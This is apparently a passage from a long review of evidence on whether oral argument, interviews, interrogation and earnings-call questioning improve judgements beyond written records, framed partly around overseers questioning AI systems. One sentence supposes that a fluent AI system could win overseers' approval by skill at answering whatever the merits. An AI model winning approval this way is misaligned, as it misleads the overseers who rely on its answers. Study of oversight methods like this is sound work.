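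The result for Thomas is in tension with one of the study's own examples. Stiglitz writes that the model learned to predict that Thomas will vote to reverse when Sotomayor criticizes the respondent, even if Thomas says little. If so, the pattern added almost nothing to what could already be predicted from the briefs.

Hearing the argument improved forecasts in criminal procedure, First Amendment, due process and union cases. It made no difference to forecasts, or made them worse, in cases about economic activity, civil rights, taxation and attorneys. The results for criminal procedure, with 10 cases, and economic activity, with 16, are suggestive. The due process result rests on three cases, and the results for unions, taxation and attorneys each rest on fewer than three.

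### What an accuracy figure can hide

General-purpose language models can also forecast votes without special training. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case from the term that began in October 2025. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case.

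Imagine a forecaster who knows only that the Court has six conservatives and three liberals, and who predicts a 6–3 conservative win every time. All nine predicted votes are right when the Court divides that way, and six of the nine are right, along with the winner, when it rules unanimously for the conservative side. The forecaster can therefore get many votes right without reading a brief. The method fails when a case that seems political is decided on other grounds. Stillwell and Harrington found that the four models failed there too, predicting too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

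Stiglitz's model shows a similar pattern. It predicted 86 per cent of votes correctly in 6–3 cases but only 66 per cent in 7–2 cases, and it was right about just one of the six cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed. This problem affects the ablation less, because both versions were given each justice's identity and could learn that justice's politics. Ideological alignment alone therefore can't explain the difference between them, though the argument may have helped the full version identify which cases would split along ideological lines.

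*How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) directly compares oral argument with ideology as a predictor of 56 signed decisions and 495 individual votes. Its measures of the argument include the words and speaking turns that the justices directed at each side, each justice's own pattern of questioning, and the counts used in earlier research. It compares these with standard ideology scores for the justices, models that combine ideology and argument, and simple rules such as always choosing the petitioner. Every method is tested on the same votes, so differences in case difficulty can't explain why one method does better than another.

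Feldman also separates predicting votes from predicting winners. A forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still name the wrong winner if the mistakes fall on justices in the majority. This helps explain why, in the 2024 term, FantasySCOTUS users were right about 81 per cent of votes but only 76 per cent of cases, while Stiglitz's model was right about 74 per cent of votes and 82 per cent of cases. In the same way, a gain of four points on votes could become a gain of eleven on cases, because a few votes can change the predicted winner.

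### When the argument points the wrong way

Even a correct reading of an argument may not improve a forecast. In *Trump v. Barbara*, about President Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, CBS News reported after the argument that the Court seemed sceptical, and the administration lost. But Feldman notes that a *Washington Post* analysis had rated its chances as extremely low before the argument, so listeners could not have learned much about who would win.

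Hearing the argument was less helpful in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the bank around the time of the crime. The records helped convict Okello Chatrie, who argued that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The justices then ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search, which one account quoted by Feldman called "somewhat surprising". Chatrie was the petitioner, so always predicting a win for the petitioner would have worked better here than relying on how the argument seemed to go.

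Software predicted this case better than the reporters did. For National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), lawyers gave three commercial legal AI tools the main briefs, part of the case record and the argument transcript, and published the forecasts before the ruling. All three tools predicted that Chatrie would win, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. National Law Review stresses that this was a single case with one attempt per tool. All three tools had the transcript, so the test can't show whether the argument helped or hurt their forecasts.

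*When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, another article in Feldman's newsletter, Legalytics, reads the same argument quite differently. It scores 57 cases from the term on how closely the Court's written opinions followed the issues and reasoning raised at argument. The average is 88.55 out of 100, and *Chatrie* scores 87.8. According to the article, the justices' privacy concerns at argument "forecast the search holding".

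Both accounts can be accurate. The justices may have voiced the privacy concerns that later prevailed while sounding overall as though the government would win. But the reporters had to judge the argument without knowing the result, whereas the scores in *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion* come from comparing each transcript with the finished opinion, which makes it much easier to pick out the remarks that mattered.

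The high average also lacks a baseline. An opinion and an argument in the same case deal with the same legal question, so they would overlap heavily even if the justices had learned nothing from counsel. The briefs might score just as well. A total usually correlates with its parts, so the strong correlations the article cites as validation, such as 0.93 between the total score and continuity of reasoning, are weak evidence that the score is valid.

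### A better forecast without a changed vote

The ablation measures how important oral argument is to someone trying to predict the justices. Stiglitz presents it as support for Chief Justice Roberts's view that oral argument is "terribly, terribly important", rather than largely ceremonial, which Stiglitz says is the conventional view among scholars. But Roberts was talking about its importance to the justices themselves.

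Hearing oral argument can improve a forecast of the justices' votes even if the argument changes none of them. Suppose that all nine justices cast final votes after reading the briefs, before hearing argument. They would still question the lawyers, and they would probably still press harder on the side they had voted against. A forecaster who heard them would do better than one who had only read the briefs, and the improvement could easily be as large as the one in the 2024 term.

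The justices often lean one way before the argument starts, so it may influence them less than they like to suggest. Above the Law notes that researchers disagree about how much it does. The ablation cannot settle that disagreement, because the transcript features that Stiglitz lists mostly describe what the justices did: whom they questioned, how favourably, and who interrupted. A model can learn from these features without assessing whether a lawyer gave a good answer.

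The argument may have influenced Alito and Thomas even though it barely improved the forecasts of their votes. A justice might hear a persuasive answer, say nothing and change sides. The answer would be in the transcript, but a model that mainly tracks questions and interruptions would probably miss it. A vote can also be easy to predict from the argument without having been affected by it, so the improvement in a forecast doesn't measure the argument's influence.

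## Do better answers change votes, or do stronger cases produce better answers?

Much of the evidence on whether the lawyers' answers influence the justices comes from the notes of Justice Harry Blackmun, who sat on the Court from 1970 to 1994. At nearly every argument, he wrote down what each lawyer said and usually added a grade. One lawyer got a C and the remark "He goes too far". Another got a 4 out of 8 for a talk about Nebraska's bail laws that Blackmun found "very confusing". John Roberts, who argued many cases before he became Chief Justice, once got a 6 and the comment "better than usual".

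### Grading the lawyers

In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) used these grades to predict how Blackmun's colleagues voted in a random sample of 539 cases, about one in seven of those argued during his time on the Court. Johnson, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2007) described the data more fully in *Oral Advocacy Before the United States Supreme Court*.

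Blackmun used letter grades until 1974, marks out of 100 until 1977 and an eight-point scale after that. To make the grades comparable, Johnson and colleagues turned each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for its scale:

*z* = (grade − average grade) / standard deviation

On the eight-point scale, the average score was 4.88 and the standard deviation was 0.85, so a 6 is 1.3 standard deviations above average, or a *z* of 1.3. Antonin Scalia, who argued one case before he became a justice, scored 85 out of 100 when the average was 77.4 and the standard deviation was 4.4, giving him a *z* of 1.7. Subtracting one lawyer's *z* from the other's measures how much better one side argued.

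Blackmun seems to have graded content more than delivery. Johnson and colleagues classified every sentence of his notes in 70 cases and found that 1,064 dealt with the substance of an argument and only 49 with style or general impressions. Moving from the greatest ideological distance between Blackmun and a lawyer to the closest agreement raised the grade by only about 1.2 points out of 100. Credentials mattered more, with former Supreme Court clerks scoring 1.7 points higher than other lawyers and the most experienced advocates scoring 7 points higher than beginners. Together, these factors explain only 19 per cent of the variation in grades. The rest could reflect how well the lawyer did on the day, or how easy the case was to argue.

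Blackmun may also have decided how to vote and then given that side's lawyer the better grade. Johnson and colleagues therefore predicted only the other justices' votes, controlling for how close each justice was ideologically to each side. They estimated that a justice had a 77.9 per cent chance of voting to reverse when the petitioner's lawyer was clearly better, and a 38.6 per cent chance when the opposing lawyer was.

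That is a much wider gap than question counts produce. But Johnson and colleagues found that a good argument mattered no more in complex cases than in simple ones. If lawyers win votes by supplying information, it should matter more in complex cases, where the justices have more to clear up. The study's measure of complexity may have missed what the justices find difficult, or half an hour may be too short to explain a really complicated case. Still, the result is weak evidence against the idea that the grades reflect how much useful information the justices receive.

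### When an easy case makes a lawyer look good

The political scientist Jeffrey Lax suggested a different explanation in an email published on the politics blog The Monkey Cage. Some cases are easier to argue one way than the other, at least in front of a particular set of justices. The lawyer with the easier side can give better answers, gets a better grade and wins. The grade would then reflect the strength of the case, and the argument itself might have changed no votes. Lax added that parties with winnable cases can probably attract better lawyers, so the link between credentials and grades fits his explanation too.

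Leaving out Blackmun's votes removes any bias peculiar to him, but it does not solve this problem. If a case looks weak in the briefs, it looks weak to all the justices, so Blackmun gives its lawyer a poor grade and his colleagues vote against it for the same reason.

Lax also doubted the control for ideology. Johnson and colleagues scored Blackmun's ideological agreement with a lawyer from his position that year and whether the lawyer argued the liberal or the conservative side. All liberal-side lawyers in a given year therefore have the same score, however radical their arguments. The variable mainly tracks Blackmun's drift from one of the most conservative justices to one of the most liberal. If he gave a lawyer a lower grade for asking the Court for too much, the control would not account for that.

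Lax also wondered how information could move justices of opposite politics towards the same side. A fact that helps a liberal justice reach a liberal result ought to push a conservative justice the other way. He thought a good argument might reduce the uncertainty around a position, making it more attractive to everyone.

Johnson and colleagues had anticipated Lax's main objection in a footnote, which he quotes. They argued that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position, so differences in grades more plausibly come from the lawyers than from the facts. They also accepted the drawback of leaving case facts out of the model because doing so let them draw conclusions about all areas of law at once. Lax agreed that the cases are generally difficult, but argued that even in difficult cases one outcome is often more likely than the other. He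 also thought that without the facts, Johnson and colleagues could not justifiably claim that argument had caused the votes.

The footnote is a weak answer, but the 2007 article has stronger evidence. Petitioners win most cases at the Court, so if grades simply followed the stronger case, petitioners' lawyers should have had better grades. They had slightly worse ones, even allowing for credentials. Some of Blackmun's notes also show him judging the lawyer separately from the case. He gave a 6 to a lawyer who, he wrote, was making the most of "a thin, tough case". In another case he wrote, "The argument has persuaded me to reverse", next to a grade of 5, which was about average. Blackmun was evidently doing more than picking the likely winner, though a few notes can't rule out that the strength of a case affected the grades.

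Lax's explanation, that weak cases produce weak answers even from good lawyers, is the more encouraging one for an overseer who wants to learn the truth, because the overseer can then learn something about the case from the answers. If better lawyers instead win votes whatever the merits, live questioning rewards skill at answering, and a fluent AI system or a well-rehearsed developer could benefit in the same way. But even if Lax is right, the answers add information only when the weakness was not already plain from the documents, and the 2006 study had no measure of the briefs.

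### Adding the briefs

Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, came closest to comparing the live exchange with the document. They found the briefs for 489 of the 539 cases. To measure writing quality, they used BriefCatch, an editing tool for lawyers that scores briefs out of 100 on features such as sentence length, transitions, lively wording and the absence of legalese. To measure substance, they counted the Supreme Court precedents each brief cited. They then added the difference between the two sides' briefs to a model of the justices' votes, which also included Blackmun's grades, the justices' ideology and whether only one side had an elite lawyer. They gave each case its own baseline because votes in the same case tend to be correlated.

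The table below gives the estimated chance that a justice votes for the petitioner when one factor is one standard deviation from its average and everything else is average. When everything is average, the chance is 62 per cent. Corley and Feldman report the figures for oral grades and precedents, and the figures for writing quality and ideology are calculated from their coefficients.

| What differs | Favours the respondent party | Favours the petitioner |
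|---|---|---|
| Oral argument grade | 48% | 74% |
| Precedents cited in the brief | 55% | 69% |
| Writing quality of the brief | 67% | 57% |
| Ideology of the justice | 29% | 87% |

The oral grade still predicted votes, with a coefficient more than three and a half times its standard error. A large advantage in precedents cited was also associated with winning, but the evidence is weaker. Its coefficient is about 1.9 times its standard error, which is enough for the one-sided test Corley and Feldman used but probably not for the more usual two-sided test. Better writing was associated with losing, though that could easily be chance. Replacing BriefCatch with Grammarly, a general writing checker, made little difference. In 2016 Feldman found that justices tended to vote for the side with the better-written brief, but that study did not control for the quality of the oral argument.

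So including measures of the briefs did not make the oral effect disappear. At two standard deviations, Corley and Feldman's estimates run from 35 to 83 per cent, a range at least as wide as the original study's. But they used a different kind of model and report no version of it without the briefs, so comparing the two ranges does not show whether including the briefs reduced the effect.

The percentages in the table also apply to a case in which nothing unmeasured favours either side. In a lopsided case, a better lawyer changes the odds of winning by the same factor but the probability by much less. A rough average over the whole range of cases, using the same coefficients, puts the effect of the oral grade at about 49 to 64 per cent instead of 48 to 74.

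Corley and Feldman's model gives an estimate of how lopsided the cases are, which bears on the footnote's claim that neither side usually has a clear advantage. After accounting for grades, briefs, lawyers and ideology, one standard deviation in the remaining differences between cases has nearly five times the effect of one standard deviation in the oral grade. A typical justice has a 62 per cent chance of voting for the petitioner in an average case, 96 per cent in a case one standard deviation more favourable to the petitioner, and 10 per cent in a case less favourable by the same amount. Not all of these differences come from the strength of the case, because they include anything else that moves the justices together, such as their influence on one another and any quality in the lawyers' work that the measures missed. But the differences are large enough for Lax's explanation to be plausible.

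The comparison also depends on whether the brief measures capture what a brief contributes. BriefCatch cannot measure whether an argument is right, so a beautifully written brief for a hopeless claim would score highly. It also gives higher scores to a modern style, which may be an odd standard for briefs from the 1970s. The scores hardly vary, with both sides averaging between 74 and 75 and a standard deviation of under five points.

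Counting precedents comes closer to measuring substance, but it gives a decisive ruling and a passing reference equal weight. Lax's objection also applies here, since a party with more law on its side has more precedents to cite. Corley and Feldman themselves describe the count as only one component of a brief's substance and note that Blackmun's single grade covered both the substance and the style of an oral argument.

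This imbalance could alone produce their main result. Suppose that oral argument had no influence, and that Blackmun's grade mostly reflected how convincing he had found the brief. His grade would then measure the brief better than either the software or the count, and it would still predict votes after Corley and Feldman controlled for both. Johnson and colleagues conceded in 2007 that they could not rule out that the briefs had influenced the grades, since a lawyer who argues well has probably also written well. They replied that the results would still show that lawyers matter. That is a fair defence of their claim, but it does not separate the effect of what the justices heard from the effect of what they had read. To do that, researchers would need the same reader to have graded each brief before hearing the argument.

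### The same judge, before and after

Lax's objection is weaker when a study follows one justice through one case than when it compares different cases, because the justice's view before argument already reflects what the briefs reveal about the case. In *Voting Fluidity and Oral Argument on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Ringsmuth, Bryan and Johnson (2013) used data on the positions that Blackmun and his colleague Lewis Powell took before argument. They found that oral argument persuaded justices to switch their votes in "a significant minority of cases", and that high-quality lawyers played a central role in the switches.

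This is the best evidence from the Court that live argument changes decisions, but between first viewing a case and casting a final vote, justices also confer, read further and circulate drafts. According to Epstein, Landes and Posner's *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), justices rarely change their votes after the conference unless they are joining the majority, which they may do for the sake of consensus. Such a switch could look like an effect of argument when the justice switched because they were outnumbered. The link between switches and good lawyers makes argument a more likely cause, but only somewhat, because the majority is also more likely to have sided with the better lawyer.

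Two federal appeals judges, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, kept a record that avoids most of this difficulty. Johnson and colleagues recount that the judges noted their views of cases before and after argument between September 1982 and June 1983. Bright's view changed in 31 per cent of the cases and Arnold's in 17 per cent. They sat on the same court in the same months, so the difference probably has more to do with the judges than with the lawyers. Arnold may have settled more firmly on an answer beforehand, or Bright may have counted smaller changes. Bright published the figures in an article defending oral argument. Neither judge had a comparison group, so some of their views might have changed just as much after another hour alone with the briefs.

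Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote in 1928 of a judge on New York's highest court who tracked his impressions immediately after argument and found that they matched his final vote 90 per cent of the time. Later study evidently rarely changed his mind. But he may have formed those impressions while reading the briefs, and without a note of his views from before the argument, we can't tell whether the argument affected them.

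### From the argument into the opinion

Oral argument can also affect a decision without changing who wins. Timothy Johnson, who worked on both the grading and the vote-switching studies, looked for this effect in 2001. According to Corley and Feldman, he compared the issues raised only in oral argument with the syllabus, the summary printed at the start of the majority opinion. A significant percentage of the points in the syllabi came from oral argument, and he concluded that argument is an independent source of information for the justices.

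Justice Powell planned to use an argument this way in a 1973 case. In his notes, he called a government lawyer's performance an "excellent argument" and reminded himself to use the transcript if he wrote the opinion.

Johnson's study comes closer to measuring added information than any count of votes, because Johnson looked for content in the decision that was not in the briefs. But some of that content may have come from the justices. A justice might notice a gap while reading the briefs and ask about it at argument. Even if the lawyer's reply was useless, the new issue would appear in the transcript and later in the opinion but not in the briefs, although nobody had learned of it from the exchange. To settle this, a researcher would have to separate points that first appeared in a lawyer's answer from those that first appeared in a justice's question.

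Opinions draw much more on the briefs than on oral argument. According to Corley and Feldman, the justices cited briefs in about 87 per cent of the argued cases in the 2018 term. Feldman also found 22 cases between 1955 and 1993 in which at least 30 per cent of the majority opinion's language matched one side's brief.

### What the justices say

Justices who compare briefs with oral argument tend to put the briefs first. Roberts called oral argument "the tip of the iceberg", more visible than the briefs but less important. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought it "far less important than the brief". The advocate Carter Phillips, who has argued more than 80 cases before the Court, attributed 99.9 per cent of the decision to the briefs. Justice Clarence Thomas, explaining why he saw no need for so many questions, said that justices have made up their minds before oral argument 99 per cent of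 the time. *Does Oral Argument in the U.S. Supreme Court Really Matter?* (2011) quotes his remark at the start.

Other justices have rated oral argument much higher. Robert Jackson wrote in 1951 that it was always of the highest importance and often controlled the result. Scalia thought it "a dog and pony show" before he joined the Court, but he came to believe that it can put things in perspective in a way a brief can't. Rehnquist thought its main advantage was that it lets counsel respond to judges' concerns they hadn't anticipated when writing the brief.

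Most of these statements are compatible with one another and with the studies, since the briefs can supply most of what decides a case while the argument resolves some of the remaining doubts. A justice who reads a point in the brief and then hears the lawyer repeat it will also naturally credit the brief, and will credit the argument only for what the brief didn't already provide.

Justices cannot know how they would have voted without oral argument, so their own accounts are a poor guide to how much it adds. They may be better at noticing how their understanding of a case changed. Rehnquist said that in a significant minority of cases he left the bench feeling differently from when he arrived, though the change was "seldom a full one-hundred-and-eighty-degree swing". Justice William Brennan said that his whole notion of a case often crystallised at argument, although argument did not control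 his votes. A study that counts only votes would miss such changes, even if they affected the Court's written opinion.

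## Does questioning people make judgements more accurate when the right answer is known?

Rehnquist could tell that an argument had changed his view of a case, but he could not check whether the new view was more accurate. In some other settings, judgements can be checked against the right answer. A student's grades arrive at the end of the semester, and an experimenter knows which volunteers are lying.

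### Predicting a student's grades

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. By the end of their training and a year of postgraduate work, they had done about as well as the students the school had originally chosen. The interviews had evidently not picked out the better doctors. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) begin *Belief in the unstructured interview* with this case, then test whether interviews can make predictions worse.

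The experimenters paid 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Each participant knew the student's age, subject, year and course schedule, and interviewed the student for 20 minutes. The experimenters then revealed the student's earlier GPA and explained that it was the best statistical predictor available. For comparison, 68 of the 76 also predicted a second student's GPA without an interview, using the same kinds of background information.

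In a second experiment, 64 other students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual grades. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in ranking and spacing, and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Conducting the interview | Watching a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPA alone, with no human judgement | 0.65 | 0.37 |
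| Human judgement without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Human judgement with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Conducting an interview halved the correlation between predicted and actual GPA. For each extra point of actual GPA, predictions rose by about half a point without an interview and about a quarter of a point with one. In the second experiment, watching an interview made almost no difference, probably because earlier grades predicted that group's results less well, which left less accuracy to lose. When Dana and colleagues combined the two experiments, the loss of accuracy was still statistically significant.

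The first experiment used only five interviewees and seven semester grades, so a few unusual students could have greatly affected the result. The participants also met the student before they saw the earlier GPA. A justice or an AI overseer usually reads the documents first, and someone who has already made a forecast from them might be harder to mislead.

The interviewers' confidence did not depend on whether the answers meant anything. Some interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break halfway through, their interviewee secretly began to answer at random, based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you study every evening?" would get a yes, and "Do you like your classes?" a no.

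None of the interviewers who received random answers exposed the trick. On a four-point scale, their average agreement that the interview had given them valuable information was 3.31, compared with 3.00 for those who got honest answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. None of these differences was significant. In the second experiment, 32 people watched a recording of an interview that was random throughout. After learning that half of the recordings were random, 19 of them thought the one they had watched was honest.

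People can build a coherent story from almost any set of answers, which Dana and colleagues call *sensemaking*. They describe a job candidate who arrived 25 minutes late and impressed the panel with her composure. She had been given the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel offered her the job without asking a question that would have revealed this.

People also seem to want interviews whether or not they help. Dana and colleagues described the first experiment's methods to 169 more students and asked them to rank the methods by how accurate the predictions would be. Fifty-seven per cent ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

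### Fixed questions and fixed scores

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a scale set beforehand. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses revised estimates, first published in 2022, of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Structured interviews have an estimated average correlation of 0.42 with current or later performance, the highest of any method examined. The average for unstructured interviews is 0.19.

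An influential summary from 1998 had put the figures at 0.51 and 0.38. Most of the change comes from how researchers correct for *range restriction*. If an employer hires only people who interview well, those hired have similar interview scores, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had almost never hired using the interview under study, so Sackett and colleagues argue that a large adjustment makes no sense for those studies.

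Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because it adjusts some methods for range restriction and not others. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these criticisms are unrelated to their cautious approach to range restriction. Structured interviews also came out ahead on the older figures, so the dispute affects the size of their advantage more than its direction. Validity also varies widely between settings. In the middle 80 per cent of settings, it runs from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews, while the bottom of the range for unstructured interviews is just below zero.

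The validity of 0.42 describes the interview on its own, so it doesn't measure what the interview adds to other hiring methods. Sackett and colleagues also calculated the best way to combine six methods, including ability tests and questionnaires about a candidate's background. The structured interview got the largest weight, 0.39, so it contributes something the others do not. This calculation uses averages from many studies rather than data from one group of candidates who went through all six methods. Job performance is also an imperfect ground truth, because studies sometimes measure it with a single overall rating.

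The gap between 0.19 and 0.42 could decide whether an interview helps or hurts. Suppose a judge puts the written record and the interview on the same scale and adds them together, giving them weights *w*<sub>R</sub> and *w*<sub>I</sub>. If the two are unrelated to each other and have validities *r*<sub>R</sub> and *r*<sub>I</sub>, the validity of the combined prediction is

(*w*<sub>R</sub> *r*<sub>R</sub> + *w*<sub>I</sub> *r*<sub>I</sub>) / √(*w*<sub>R</sub>² + *w*<sub>I</sub>²)

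The following figures assume a record with a validity of 0.65, like the earlier grades in the first experiment. They are only an illustration, because the interview validities come from hiring.

| Validity of the interview alone | Best possible weights | Equal weights | Interview counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (unstructured) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0.42 (structured) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

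With the best weights, adding even the weak interview slightly improves on the 0.65 from the record alone. With equal weights, adding it makes the prediction worse, although it contains real information. Dana and colleagues call this loss *dilution*. The better interview helps in all three columns. As a remedy for dilution, the arithmetic suggests scoring the interview separately and deciding how much it will count before meeting anyone.

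Yet an interview that follows a fixed list of questions is not live questioning. The advantage of structured interviews may come entirely from asking everyone relevant questions and scoring the answers consistently. Comparing structured and unstructured interviews therefore doesn't show whether a good follow-up question makes judgements more accurate. Research on lie detection comes closer to testing this.

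### Spotting lies by watching and by asking

In most lie-detection experiments, people watch or listen to statements and judge which are true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no special aids or training, were right 54 per cent of the time. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

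Experimenters usually present equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines the effects of this even split. Lies may be much rarer outside the laboratory. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, a judge with Bond and DePaulo's rates would correctly call 47 of them lies but would also call 351 true statements lies, so only about one accusation in eight would be right.

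*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006), a review of 108 studies with 16,537 subjects, found that neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy in detecting lies, and that police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than other people.

Letting the judge ask questions does little by itself to make judgements more accurate. In Hartwig's 2005 Gothenburg doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, 30 experienced police officers questioned mock suspects in any way they liked and also watched a video of a colleague's interrogation. They were right 56.7 per cent of the time in both situations. With so few officers, the experiment could have missed even a gain of 20 percentage points. But the result agrees with a broader review, *Active Deception Detection*, in which the communication researcher Timothy Levine reports that merely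 interacting with someone or asking questions works about as well as watching passively.

### Questioning with the evidence held back

An interviewer who has some evidence can judge much more accurately by choosing when to reveal it. Researchers call this the strategic use of evidence. Imagine cash disappears from a locked office, and the door log shows that an employee called Sam used a key card to enter at 6.40 pm.

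Before the interview, the investigator lists innocent explanations for the log entry, such as Sam going back for a coat or lending the card to a colleague. The investigator then asks Sam to describe the evening, and listens without interrupting or mentioning the log. *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (2020) describes this uninterrupted account as the start of the method.

The investigator then asks specifically whether Sam returned to that floor after work and whether anyone else had the card. If Sam answers no to both, Sam has ruled out the innocent explanations before knowing that one will be needed. The investigator waits until after these answers to reveal the log and ask Sam to explain it.

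If Sam had only gone back for a coat, Sam would probably have said so, having no reason to hide it. A guilty Sam would be more likely to avoid mentioning the office, and would then be committed to an account that the log contradicts. If the investigator had started with the log, a guilty Sam could have invented the coat and told much the same story as an innocent one. *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions* describes this as the danger of disclosing evidence early. In interviews with 82 mock suspects, Hartwig found that the guilty more often planned how to appear truthful, while the innocent tended to describe what had happened and trust that their innocence would show.

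In this method, the investigator decides beforehand that contradicting the evidence will count against Sam and that looking nervous will not. The investigator can still adapt the wording and order of the questions to Sam's answers.

Hartwig first tested when to reveal the evidence during questioning. Experimenters questioned 58 mock suspects while 116 other people watched the interviews. Those who saw the evidence revealed late judged 61.7 per cent of the suspects correctly, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw it revealed early. If the groups had 60 and 56 people, which would fit these percentages, the difference between them is only just significant, and the late group's score isn't clearly better than guessing.

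A larger effect appeared when the people making the judgements also asked the questions. *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) reports an experiment, also included in the thesis, in which 82 police trainees each interviewed one of 82 mock suspects. Trainees who had learned to use the evidence strategically were right 85.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the others. If the two groups were equal in size, that is 35 correct judgements out of 41, compared with 23 out of 41. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points. Liars questioned by the trained group also contradicted the evidence more, as the theory predicts.

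A verdict of "lying" is stronger evidence when the interviewer reaches it much more often about liars than about truth-tellers. Bond and DePaulo's judges called 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths lies, so their verdict multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.2. If the trained trainees made mistakes equally often about liars and truth-tellers, their verdict would multiply the odds by almost six. Where one statement in ten is a lie, about 39 per cent of the trainees' accusations would then be right, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary judges. That is a big improvement, but most of the people the trainees accused would still be innocent.

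These were mock suspects in a staged case, and the method depends on suspects not knowing what evidence the interviewer has. A guilty person who guesses there is a door log can volunteer the story about the coat at the start. Innocent people also sometimes leave things out, because they have forgotten them or find them embarrassing. The interviewer also needs reliable evidence to hold back. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, gave interviewers practice on simulated suspects and reported preliminary evidence that the training carried over to interviews with people.

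### What an expert can get out of a liar

Levine and his team thought that most earlier research was unrealistic because it had people try to detect lies by passively watching for signs of nerves. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, contrasts this with real interrogators, who ask strategic questions to get at the truth. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, says active questioning is useful because the questioner can gather facts to check the account against, prompt the other person to behave in revealing ways, and encourage an honest admission.

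In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert conducted 33 interviews and judged every one correctly. The team then showed recordings to 136 students, who were right 79.1 per cent of the time. A perfect score in 33 interviews is compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 90 per cent, and one expert might be unusually gifted. But in a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about 98 per cent of the time. Neither experiment shows how well an ordinary interviewer would do.

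The students' score is more informative for anyone who has to rely on other people's questioning. They asked no questions, yet they scored 25 points above the usual 54 per cent. The comparison is rough because the interviews differed from those in earlier studies, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from the answers the expert drew out, and that a recording preserved it. The result doesn't show how much more the students would have learned by asking their own questions, because the expert, who scored higher, was also far more skilled.

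Hartwig's observers, who watched questioners reveal evidence late, improved much less in accuracy than Levine's students did. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell why, but neither result suggests that an overseer has to be present for the questioning. Good questions may help someone reading the transcript nearly as much as the person who asks them.

### Analysts on an earnings call

When a listed company reports its results, its managers usually hold a conference call in which they give a prepared presentation and then take questions from financial analysts. This is similar to the arrangement at the Supreme Court, except that investors can react to each part as it happens.

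Matsumoto, Pronk and Roelofsen (2011), in *What Makes Conference Calls Useful?*, compared the information in managers' presentations with that in their discussions with analysts. They concluded that active questioning by analysts makes the calls more informative, especially when the company has done badly. Managers disclosed more in their presentations after poor results, but the discussions became even more informative relative to the presentations. Roelofsen's doctoral thesis (2010), which includes a chapter with the same title, uses call transcripts, analysts' forecasts and the stock market's reactions during the calls. When managers disclosed little in their presentations, analysts probed harder and the discussions ran longer.

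This fits the idea that questions are most useful where the prepared statement leaves something out. Analysts can also check an answer against the company's published accounts and, later, against its results. Dana and colleagues' interviewers had no such figures for most of what they heard.

A moving share price, however, shows only that investors have changed their minds, not that they have learned the truth, much as a vote shows only what a justice concluded. Some of the movement during the discussion could also be a delayed reaction to the presentation or a reaction to the questions. If a respected analyst sounds worried, investors may sell before the manager answers. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to check whether forecasts made after the discussion came closer to the company's later earnings than forecasts made after the presentation alone.

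Ang (2017), in *Say It Again Sam*, summarises a study that compared the words managers used when presenting on a call with the words they used when answering analysts. Calls were more informative when the two overlapped less and when analysts were more engaged. Word overlap is an indirect measure, because new words can come from a change of subject as easily as from a candid answer. But a manager who answers by repeating the script gives listeners little new information.

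## Why might a question establish what no report can?

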